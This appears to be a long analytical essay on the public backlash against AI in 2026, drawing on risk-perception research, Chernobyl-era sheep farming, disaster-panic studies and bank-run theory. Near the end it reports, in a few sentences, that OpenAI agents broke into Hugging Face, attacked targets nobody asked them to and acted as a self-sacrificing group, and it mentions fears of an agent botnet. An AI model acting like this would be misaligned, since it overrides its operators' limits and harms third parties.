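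Sun gives the example of how researchers imagine utopia. Many she knows look forward to a universal basic income and endless leisure, but she says that most Americans want to work. In a poll reported by Teslo, 65% rejected a world without work. If that is right, companies are offering as a reward something that many people would see as a loss. But Sun exaggerates when she calls basic income extremely unpopular. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 45% of Americans favored paying every adult $1,000 a month.

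Technologists may also assume that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it, which scholars of science communication call the deficit model. Sometimes people do lack knowledge. Although Sun sympathizes with the backlash, she thinks laws about data centers' water use would waste legislators' energy. But someone who learns that a data center uses less water than they feared may still object that a rich company is changing their town without asking them.

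Many of the industry's messages were meant for investors and researchers rather than the public. Sun says AI companies spent their first five years courting investors and scarce technical talent. The claim that AI would do most human work suggested an enormous market to investors, while researchers who feared extinction wanted a boss who shared that fear. Sun thinks some executives pretended to care about safety to attract these researchers. The executives' statements stayed on the record, and Sanders made one of his anti-AI videos largely from clips of them. When the same executives later described AI as a helpful tool, many people thought they were changing their story.

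Some insiders have noticed the problem. In a survey from around 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts described what their community was getting wrong. Their biggest complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity, Transformer reports. Leicht concedes there is "a huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are on the inside and the rest of the world, and says he has no solution.

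### Expecting acquiescence and expecting havoc

Technologists can misjudge the public in opposite directions. Some expect people to put up with whatever comes. Sun points out that the industry has alerted the country to AI, and asks whether anyone expected people to "stay quiet and meekly accept what's to come". An executive who announces mass unemployment without a plan for the unemployed seems to expect people to accept it quietly.

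Others, including some effective altruists, have expected havoc if the public hears the truth. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through careful reasoning, supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. Critics find the view patronizing, since most people have learned about climate change without any breakdown of order. Defenders reply that climate change became a partisan issue, and many politicians felt obliged to oppose any action. Herd shares that worry and notes that public belief in climate change fell for a time even as the evidence grew. But polarization is a different danger from havoc, and advocates can reduce it by finding allies in both parties. If they stay silent, the parties may choose sides without them.

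Safety advocates also had a better reason for discretion. They worried that publicity might encourage ambitious people to build the technology they feared. Transformer writes that this concern wasn't paranoid, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. The forecast was about entrepreneurs rather than the public, and it was correct. It is a much weaker reason for silence now that the race to build advanced AI is under way.

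Both errors discourage people from consulting the public, since consultation seems unnecessary if the public will acquiesce and unwise if it will cause havoc. Transformer argues that the safety community worked behind closed doors for years, leaving a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few radicalized individuals have filled.

### The quarrel of August 2026

In August 2026 several of the industry's leading figures argued in public about who had turned people against AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the essay *The Future is for Everyone* on August 10. He wrote that he was surprised so many AI developers talked of doom, and that he didn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He promised personal AI agents for everyone, predicted that employment would rise, and offered towns with data centers a "community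 compact" of well-paid jobs, investment in schools and stable energy prices. He said tax revenue from a Meta project had given teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, a $50,000 bonus that year. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that a Meta model had hacked another company only days before the essay appeared.

Sun had often heard an answer to Zuckerberg's question from researchers, who told her that if they didn't build it, their rivals would.

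On the podcast *All-In*, the investor Gavin Baker then accused Amodei of feeding the public's negative view of AI, which Baker thought had contributed to opposition to data centers, and called on him to present AI more positively. David Sacks, a host of the podcast who had been President Trump's AI adviser, repeated his charge that Amodei uses fear to win regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with. This charge applies Andreessen's argument about bootleggers to a single company. Amodei replied, according to Fortune, that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets.

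Amodei agreed that the public dislikes AI, but he called this "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he said that ordinary people always suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of finding some new way to cheat them. He thought a cheerful advertising campaign would fail, because the promise that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché that most people find deceptive. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He also denied that he had been unusually gloomy. Сизов (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the exchange titled *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*, writes that Amodei said he had given risks and benefits roughly equal weight in his writing.

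Baker has a point about the effect of warnings. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) argues that airlines found mentioning a fear about themselves worse than saying nothing. Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Fortune (2026) observed that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had softened their message on jobs as their companies prepared to go public, which gave people another reason to doubt them.

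But if warnings were the main cause of the hostility, people should trust optimistic executives much more than pessimistic ones. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four young Americans did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, while about 70% said the same of Altman and Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg, the optimist, has only a small advantage, although years of complaints about social media also count against him.

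Baker's remedy, a more positive spokesman, also looks doubtful. The title of WIRED's *Silicon Valley Doesn't Get Why You Hate AI* places the misunderstanding with the technologists. A Chinese summary of WIRED's reporting, 凤凰网's *美国年轻人为何越来越讨厌AI？* (2026), describes a Searchlight Institute study in which different messages about AI barely changed people's views of its effects on society. A survey message is weak exposure compared with several years of headlines, so warnings may still have done some of the damage. But the study gives little reason to think a more positive spokesman could undo it.

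Amodei's explanation is also incomplete, because decades-old distrust can't by itself explain why the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to more than half. WIRED's explanation, as 凤凰网 summarizes it, is that AI had begun to affect jobs, schools, artists' rights and local communities, and that people feared where these changes would lead. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, blames fear, worsening products, data centers and the tech oligarchs. He opens with the example of students loudly booing Eric Schmidt, a co-author of the MAIM proposal, when he heralded the coming of AI in a graduation speech.

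### Who saw it coming

Testing the claim that technologists misjudge the public requires comparing their predictions with what happened, but few technologists wrote their predictions down. Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Sun relies heavily on private conversations in San Francisco, and 17 safety experts' description of their field as insular is a self-assessment.

Several people in or close to the field did foresee a backlash. Bostrom and Miller both warned of one in 2023, Herd thought opinion could change suddenly, and Lin assumes public anger. But hindsight makes such forecasts look better than they were. Nobody in 2026 has much reason to look for a 2023 essay that predicted public indifference, so failed forecasts are hard to count.

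The successful forecasts were also weaker in their details than in their conclusions. Miller named unemployment as a trigger but didn't mention data centers, which became one of the main targets. He expected shame to drive researchers out, which has not happened so far. He also said he was not talking about a violent crusade against thinking machines like the one in the novel *Dune*, but the man arrested for throwing a firebomb at Altman's house in April 2026 had reportedly named himself online after that crusade.

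One of Herd's readers made predictions that were easier to check. The reader expected 10–50% of the public to want AI banned at any cost, a range so wide that the prediction would be hard to get wrong. The reader also expected Republicans to favor faster AI development and Democrats to favor safety, which has proved only partly true. Sacks and Andreessen have worked to associate AI safety with the left, but the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the ban on state AI laws, and Sun names Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, among the likely presidential candidates with bold plans for AI.

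People outside the industry were also slow to notice the change. When Sun visited Washington in February 2026, she heard that most policymakers were too paralyzed to act on AI. By late March they were scrambling to produce an agenda. Politicians depend on understanding voters and meet far more of them than AI researchers do, so their surprise suggests this change in opinion was hard for anyone to predict.

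## The view that public alarm is reasonable

Someone who foresees public anger at AI can still misread it by assuming that angry people must have their facts wrong. The main arguments against that assumption come from older disputes over guns, nuclear power and factory machines.

### Errors or values

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein blamed much public conflict over risk on fast, intuitive thinking, such as the availability heuristic. He wanted to move decisions about risk to expert agencies that had some protection from politics and would compare costs and benefits slowly and deliberately.

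*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) calls this the "irrational weigher" model, in which people try to weigh a danger and get it wrong. It proposes instead a "cultural evaluator" model, in which people judge a danger partly by what it means for the kind of society they want, which it calls cultural cognition. For example, someone who admires private enterprise may hear a warning about industrial pollution as an attack on people they respect and doubt it, while someone who distrusts big business may find the same warning easy to believe.

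Their model explains why the public so often splits into hostile camps, as it has over climate change, gun control and the HPV vaccine. If everyone made the same hasty errors, most people should be wrong in the same direction. Kahan and his co-authors therefore object to leaving such questions to experts. They argue that cost-benefit analysis may remove factual mistakes from the law, but that it also removes voters' ideas about what a good society looks like.

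In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a product of limited rationality, since people pick up many of their beliefs from those around them. He wrote that officials should respect people's values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact." In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that worldviews shape experts' judgments too, and that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular fears.

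Kahan's group spent the next ten years testing Sunstein's reply. If hasty thinking caused the conflict, careful thinkers should agree with each other more than other people do. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) reports that the people most inclined to slow, effortful reasoning were instead the most divided over climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. In one experiment, people interpreted a table of invented results. When the table was about a skin cream, those who were good with numbers did better. When a similar table was about gun control, skill with numbers helped people a great deal if the right answer suited their politics, but hardly at all if it didn't.

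This undermines Sunstein's diagnosis but not his point about facts, because a false belief is still false when someone defends it skillfully. Kahan and colleagues also concede that expert analysis may protect the law from a "divisive and deeply illiberal" politics, in which each side uses regulation to declare its own way of life the right one. Kahan suggests in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Balkinization, 2005) that this argument might even be a decisive defense of Sunstein's book.

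AI fits neither theory well. Sunstein's theory relies on agencies correcting the public with an expert answer, but AI experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Under Kahan's theory, we would expect opposing camps, but *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes opposition to the data centers behind AI as one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 midterm elections.

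### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Britain. The government said there was no risk to health. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep for three weeks in parts of North Wales and of Cumbria in northwest England, and on 24 July it made the ban indefinite. About 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep were first affected across the country, according to Nisbet (2026) in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

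The calculation behind the three-week forecast was correct, but it wrongly assumed that the lambs would take in no more caesium. A lamb excretes about half its caesium every 12 days, so on that assumption, some lambs that had 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in May should have fallen below the limit of 1,000 within about a week. Government scientists made the assumption because clay soil binds caesium and keeps it from plants. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays available to roots, so the lambs kept eating it in the new grass. Some ecologists later said that they had known this and told the government at the time.

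The sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed the farmers. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne (1992) found that the scientists' ignorance of sheep damaged their credibility more than their mistake about soil did. The scientists advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but there was so little of this grass that a full flock would have stripped it in days, which would also have harmed the next year's lambs. One official spoke of feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said sheep would not eat.

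Scientists also spread bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots to see whether sheep grazing there would take up less of it. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, ruining the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored them and later quietly gave up for the reason the farmers had given. Some work of this kind did produce results, such as the study of sheep and treated pasture in *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* (Beresford, Lamb and colleagues, 1989).

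Many farmers privately suspected that the caesium had come from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex. A reactor fire there in 1957 had spread contamination, and the authorities had hidden how serious it was. The scientists' evidence against this suspicion looked decisive. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while the older material from Sellafield contained about ten times as much, and the samples seemed to match Chernobyl. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers who said that some of the caesium had been there for years were therefore right, although others had wrongly claimed that none of it came from Chernobyl.

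The government's reassurance about eating the lamb has held up better. Nisbet reports that surveys in 2010 and 2011 estimated that the most exposed consumers received no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference level of 1. But much of the caesium had decayed by then, so the surveys can't show how large the dose from unrestricted lamb would have been in 1986.

The farmers could not measure isotopes, so they judged the scientists by whether earlier predictions had come true, whether anyone admitted a mistake, and how the same institutions had behaved in 1957. Wynne considers these rational ways to judge an expert. The farmers came to respect a local research institute whose scientists lived nearby and spoke openly about uncertainty, and many helped monitor their own sheep. They never regained their trust in central government.

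A person who can't assess a laboratory's safety tests can judge AI companies in the same way, for example by what technology companies promised about social media. Such checks are better evidence of whether experts are honest and careful than of whether a particular claim is true, and distrust led some of the farmers to blame the wrong culprit. The farmers also had specialist knowledge. Most people know their own jobs and towns comparably well, which is a good reason to consult them about those, but they don't have comparable knowledge of whether an AI system could escape control. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical review of a book that used Wynne's study as a model, called the book's finding that local people had great difficulty with the science and distrusted the experts "hardly surprising".

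### The argument from consent

A person could believe everything that AI developers say about their technology and still object to it. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies that build advanced AI expose everyone to a risk of death.
2. Some of the people building it, including Hubinger and Amodei, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more.
3. The people exposed never agreed to this, and nobody has guaranteed them a share of the gains.
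4. People may refuse a serious risk that others impose on them without their agreement.

If all four are true, a person can reject advanced AI without making any factual error.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström writes that the driver at least asks his passengers, while Sam Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

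Developers would die in a catastrophe too, which is some evidence that they are sincere, but they still need permission from the other people they put in danger. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes between deciding on a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. AI developers decide, benefit and are exposed, while many other people are only exposed. The paper calls it "domination" when someone suffers from another person's decision without having a say in it.

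The second premise depends on the size of the risk. Drivers put strangers in some danger without asking them, and Häggström accepts that a tiny enough chance of extinction would not be worth discussing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Andreessen, who thinks the danger is imaginary, would reject this premise, and the argument would then cover only lesser harms such as lost jobs.

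Bostrom's work suggests an objection to the third premise. On his simplest assumptions, launching superintelligence is a good bet for almost anyone alive today, so perhaps people would agree to it if they understood the odds. But his comparison with risky surgery counts against this, because a surgeon who is certain that an operation is in the patient's interest still has to ask, and the patient may refuse.

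The fourth premise is hard to apply in practice because, if everyone had to agree, one person could stop any large project, including most of those that made modern societies rich. Santa Clara University's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* points out that nobody could send a detailed consent form to every American, and that elected officials are supposed to look after people's interests instead. Häggström also settles for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He wrote in August 2025 that nothing of the kind existed. The midterms came a little closer, but the votes concerned local data centers rather than the risk of extinction, and Americans are only about 4% of the people exposed to that risk.

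### Losing an income

People also have an economic reason to resist. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Frey distinguishes between technologies that help workers do more and technologies that replace them. He argues that workers resist the second kind when it threatens their incomes, and that they are often right about their own interests. His best-known example is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by about 46%, while real wages rose by only about 12%. Wages grew much faster later, but too late for many people whose trades had disappeared.

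Frey doesn't conclude that the Luddites should have won. Resistance can be sensible for the people who lose their jobs and still harm their grandchildren. For centuries before the Luddites, rulers who feared unrest often blocked machines that replaced workers, and he thinks this helped keep their societies poor.

Governments could compensate people who lose out from AI, but people have to believe that they will. Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* argues that workers in English-speaking countries have watched elites keep most of the gains from economic change since about 1980, and see no reason to expect anything different from AI. It suggests that people in China are more cheerful about AI because their living standards have risen so much since 1979. This is one commentator's explanation, and China differs from English-speaking countries in many other ways.

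People can lose their jobs because of AI even if it doesn't work well. Luccioni and LaCroix report that employers cited AI as the reason for more than 100,000 American job cuts in 2026, and they doubt that it had made those workers more productive or their jobs unnecessary. An employee laid off because a manager believed the advertising has as good a reason to be angry as one whom AI actually replaced.

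### Whether it is a moral panic

Luccioni and LaCroix, an AI researcher and a philosopher, accept that much public talk about AI resembles a moral panic. In sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic 1972 account, newspapers exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn some unpopular group, and the authorities impose controls that often outlast the alarm. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI panic differs because company executives and investors do much to spread it, and its target is an imaginary all-powerful machine rather than a group of people.

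Luccioni and LaCroix regard the anxieties behind public alarm about AI as justified, and list pollution, surveillance and the taking of artists' work among the causes. But they object that "AI" covers chatbots, cancer detectors and much else, so people who attack it as a single force repeat the companies' own picture of it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix think talk of "rogue" agents drew attention away from OpenAI's poor security.

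The paper calls fear of extinction inflated but doesn't estimate the risk, so it doesn't show that the fear is out of proportion. Its account of the executives' role has the same weakness as Ball's, since the warnings are older than the leading AI companies. It also goes too far in concluding that laws about "AI" must fail. "Chemicals" is just as broad a category, and governments regulate chemicals by writing rules for specific substances. Still, the paper shows how people can have good reasons for their anger but direct it at the wrong thing.

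### What good reasons do not excuse

A false belief can do harm even when it reflects sincere values. In most years since the early 1990s, a majority of Americans have told Gallup that crime was rising, although it fell for most of that period. Voters who sincerely care about safety still harm prisoners if this mistake leads to longer sentences. Sun made a similar point about AI when she warned legislators against spending their energy on data centers' water use. One way to separate values from errors is to ask whether someone would still object after learning the correct figure. Companies are partly to blame for such errors, because inaccurate numbers about AI's environmental effects spread when reliable ones are missing, as Luccioni and LaCroix note.

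A majority with understandable fears can also treat a minority unjustly. Readers may reasonably want books by human beings, but authors suspected of using AI to write have lost book deals and even jobs. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, Black and other nonwhite authors have been disproportionately accused, and detection software is biased against people writing in a second language. Democratic consent would not protect these writers, because they can easily be outvoted. Future people have no vote, and they could lose everything through extinction or a great deal through a permanent ban.

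Refusing AI also harms other people. Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes an argument similar to Bostrom's and calls AGI the only plausible way to save people now alive from dying. Patients who might have lived with its help never consented to a ban. If a healthy person's refusal is enough to stop the technology, it isn't obvious why a dying person's refusal shouldn't be enough to stop the ban.

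Defenders of the consent argument can reply that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and that a dying patient who volunteers for an experimental drug risks only their own life, while one who wants superintelligence built is asking to risk everyone's. These replies to Decker are strongest when the refusal is temporary, because a permanent ban would also deny the benefits to every later generation, including people who might have known how to build the technology safely.

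## Do people panic when warned of catastrophe?

Some AI safety advocates spoke quietly for years, partly because they expected havoc if the public believed them. Sociologists have studied how people react to tornadoes, fires, bombings and reactor accidents since about 1950, and have found very little panic, meaning flight or other self-protective action that ignores others and makes the outcome worse. People who scream and run out of a burning building are frightened, but they aren't panicking in this sense, because leaving is the right thing to do.

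### What survivors do

Around 1950 the University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center began sending interviewers to the sites of tornadoes, explosions and plane crashes soon after they happened. The American military paid for the work because it wanted to know how civilians would behave in an atomic attack. The interviewers recorded interviews with about a thousand survivors. Enrico Quarantelli, then a graduate student on the project, chose to write his thesis on panic. Decades later he told the writer Rebecca Solnit that he had struggled to find any cases.

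In the rare cases of panic that Quarantelli described in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), people fled without regard for others when they believed that a way out was closing, felt powerless against the danger, and felt that nobody would help them. People who were certain they were trapped, such as miners behind a rockfall, seldom panicked, because they had nowhere to run.

Quarantelli later co-founded the Disaster Research Center, which has carried out nearly 700 field studies. Its researchers usually arrive within days of a disaster and interview officials and residents. They have repeatedly found that survivors look for relatives and neighbors, and do much of the early rescue work before professionals arrive. Officials more often struggle to persuade people to leave than to stop them from fleeing.

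*The Nature of Collective Resilience* (2009), by John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher, examines a more frightening situation, the London bombings of July 7, 2005. Suicide bombers killed 52 people on three Underground trains and a bus. Many passengers were left in dark, smoky tunnels, not knowing whether more bombs would explode or whether help was coming. Drury and his colleagues collected accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses and counted how often each kind of behavior appeared. Selfish acts were rare and helping was common, although most of the passengers were strangers. The researchers think that facing the same danger made them feel like members of one group.

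People who pushed past the injured are unlikely to admit it to a newspaper or a psychologist, so these accounts probably understate selfishness. But the witnesses had less reason to hide it, and the field studies of other disasters reached similar conclusions.

### Two famous scares

AI researchers are warning about something that has not happened yet, unlike a bomb that has just gone off. The best-known story of a warning that caused panic is about Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on October 30, 1938, partly as news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Newspapers reported terror across the country.

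Hadley Cantril's *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) seemed to confirm that Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* had caused mass panic. Cantril, a psychologist, estimated that 6 million people had listened, that 28% of them took the play for news, and that 70% of those were frightened or disturbed, about 1.2 million people in all. But his figures relied on a poll taken six weeks later, after newspapers had widely reported a panic, and people who were disturbed did not necessarily flee. In a 2013 Slate article, the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow noted that a ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households on the night of the broadcast and found only 2% listening to Welles. They argue that newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio was taking their advertising.

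The accident at Three Mile Island is better evidence for those who fear a strong reaction. On March 30, 1979, two days after the accident began, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the reactor, a few thousand people, to leave. Using a telephone survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Cynthia Flynn estimated that about 144,000 people left, or 39% of those living within 15 miles.

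Of the households that left, 91% told Flynn that the situation had seemed dangerous and 83% that the information was confusing. It was confusing, since federal officials said publicly that they feared a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, then decided that it couldn't. Families drove away over a weekend, mostly to stay with relatives, and came home within days. They didn't abandon their neighbors or cause many accidents, so this was not panic. They may have overreacted, since little radiation was released, but nobody outside the plant could have known that on the Friday. A government that warns people about one AI system should likewise expect them to avoid many others, particularly if its experts contradict each other.

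### Officials who fear a panic

The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess think some of the attention given to frightened crowds should go to leaders instead. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), they describe officials who fear that the public will panic, officials who cause the public to panic, and officials who panic themselves. A leader's fear does more harm than an ordinary person's because a leader controls police, money and information.

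Hurricane Katrina is the standard example of elite panic, in which leaders do harm because they expect public disorder. After the storm flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the mayor and the police chief repeated rumors of murder and rape among the thousands of people sheltering in the Superdome, the city's football stadium. Six people died there, none by murder. On August 31 the mayor ordered 1,500 police officers to stop rescuing people and go after looters. Some looting did happen, but people were still waiting on rooftops.

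If Clarke and Chess are right, an AI company or government that hides an accident to keep people calm may do more damage than it would by disclosing it. People who aren't told about the accident can't protect themselves, and when they learn it was hidden, they have reason to doubt the next reassurance, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did. But secrecy can have motives other than elite panic. For example, a company may withhold the details of a security flaw because criminals could use them.

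### When it is right to run

Bank runs are an important exception to the reassuring record, because calm people can start them. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). They later shared the Nobel prize in economics for this work.

In a simplified version, a hundred people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank expects 20 of them to need their money this year, so it keeps $2,000 in cash and lends out $8,000. The loans will repay $8,800 after a year, which is $110 for each of the 80 people who wait. If the bank has to sell the loans early, it gets only half of what it lent.

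| | Everyone else who can wait does so | Everyone else withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | $110 | $0 |
| **You withdraw** | $100 | a 60% chance of $100 |

In a full run the bank can raise only $6,000, enough for the first 60 people in line. A patient depositor does best by doing what the others do, whether that is waiting or withdrawing. Each extra withdrawal forces the bank to sell $200 of loans to raise $100. If six of the 80 patient depositors withdraw, those who wait still get about $101 each. If seven withdraw, those who wait get about $99, so everyone should run, even though the bank was sound that morning.

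Knowledgeable people also join bank runs. Silicon Valley Bank's customers were largely technology start-ups and their investors, and they withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, after warning each other online. The bank had made real losses, but the speed of the withdrawals made it fail. A guarantee stops a run if people believe it. If the government promises to repay every deposit, nobody gains by withdrawing early, and the promise may cost nothing.

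A warning about AI could set off a similar run wherever one person's precaution puts others at a disadvantage. Ordinary people can do little to start one over a risk of extinction, because no place is safe and there is nothing to get before others do. AI companies and governments can start one, because each may decide to go faster if it expects its rivals to. A run is therefore more likely when competitors are warned that they are about to lose than when the public is warned that it may die.

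### Shumer's essay and the February markets

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, compared February 2026 to February 2020 (Shumer, 2026). In February 2020, someone stockpiling toilet paper because of a distant virus would have seemed to spend too much time in odd corners of the internet. He thought most people were still in the phase of finding warnings about AI overblown. According to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*, the essay was reportedly viewed more than 80 million times.

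Toilet paper is a good example of a run, since a shopper who expects others to clear the shelves should buy early too. But empty shelves are not always a sign of panic. People who stayed at home all day needed more toilet paper than before, about 40% more according to one manufacturer.

Shumer told CNBC that his core message was that people with jobs should start using and experimenting with AI. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, also read Shumer's essay as a call to adopt AI faster. This kind of fear increases AI use, because the people most afraid are those who expect their colleagues to learn the tools first. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) called the essay's tone and most of its conclusions irresponsible, but agreed with him about how quickly AI could now complete complex tasks.

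Investors could do more than readers in response to a warning, because they could sell their shares. On February 22 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a scenario written as if from June 2028, in which AI replaces so many office workers that spending collapses and unemployment passes 10%. The firm said it was not a prediction. The next day the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell about 1%, and shares in some of the companies named in the scenario, including DoorDash and American Express, fell several percent.

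The 1% drop is weak evidence of panic. New tariffs announced that weekend were also worrying investors, so nobody can say how much of the fall the scenario caused. Selling shares also isn't much like a bank run, because a falling share price doesn't force a delivery company to sell its assets, and it attracts buyers who think the fear is exaggerated. Some of the sellers may simply have learned something about businesses that AI could undercut.

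### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on X on Tuesday, September 8, that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but he thought it was inadequate for the pressure it was under, because researchers who could see the danger kept working in case a competitor moved faster without them. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. He gave up his Anthropic shares and said he was leaving the industry.

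Within about a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks added that extinction could come within a few years.

Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* reports that he was worried about superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves. This distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to be afraid of a chatbot. Maxwell (2026) includes it in the text of *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, but not in the headline.

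The BBC, the Guardian and many others picked up the story. On September 10, VandeHei and Allen wrote in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (2026) that AI was underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. On September 12, the Hindustan Times published *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026), which described worries growing intense in offices and around dinner tables.

By the same day, Dario Amodei (2026) had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI progress for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with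 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

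Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favorably. Karpf welcomed the criticism of commercial races but asked why the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Others objected to the warnings themselves. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, repeated the engineer Bryan Cantrill's complaint that it was irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. That complaint assumes the point in question, that fear spreads and does harm. Gold's own complaint was that laypeople take "10%" as an expert estimate when it comes from Hubinger, the head of alignment science, though no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Hubinger did present the figure as a personal view. The lack of a record also makes a low figure as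 doubtful as a high one, so it is a reason to explain the uncertainty rather than to keep quiet.

### What people then did

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes a much calmer reaction than its title suggests. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. One proposed a special committee, another promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Sanders said he would soon introduce a ban on superintelligence. A Republican who favored action asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", and a senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." House leaders showed little urgency. The House was due to sit for only four more days before a six-week recess, and the Speaker planned a vote on a bill about data centers.

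The recorded public response was smaller still. Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a petition that quoted Coxon's warning, had 1,577 signatures by late September. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* campaign asked people to phone Congress. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people protested outside a technology conference on September 17. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) describes a "small but vocal contingent" marching on OpenAI and Anthropic the next day. Eastman's account is hostile, but a large crowd would have supported its title better than a small one.

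Hunter's *Photos* (2026) records that hundreds of people marched on the same companies in July, two months before the warnings. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers a nationwide protest in October for a freeze on AI development. The September protests were therefore not clearly a response to Coxon, and they were also orderly.

Many people were frightened. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) opens with Molly Kinder, who stopped walking when she read the warnings on her way home from her children's elementary school. Polls that month also found widespread fear. But reporters described worried conversations rather than hoarding or flight, and the sharp fall in AI shares came two months later, in November.

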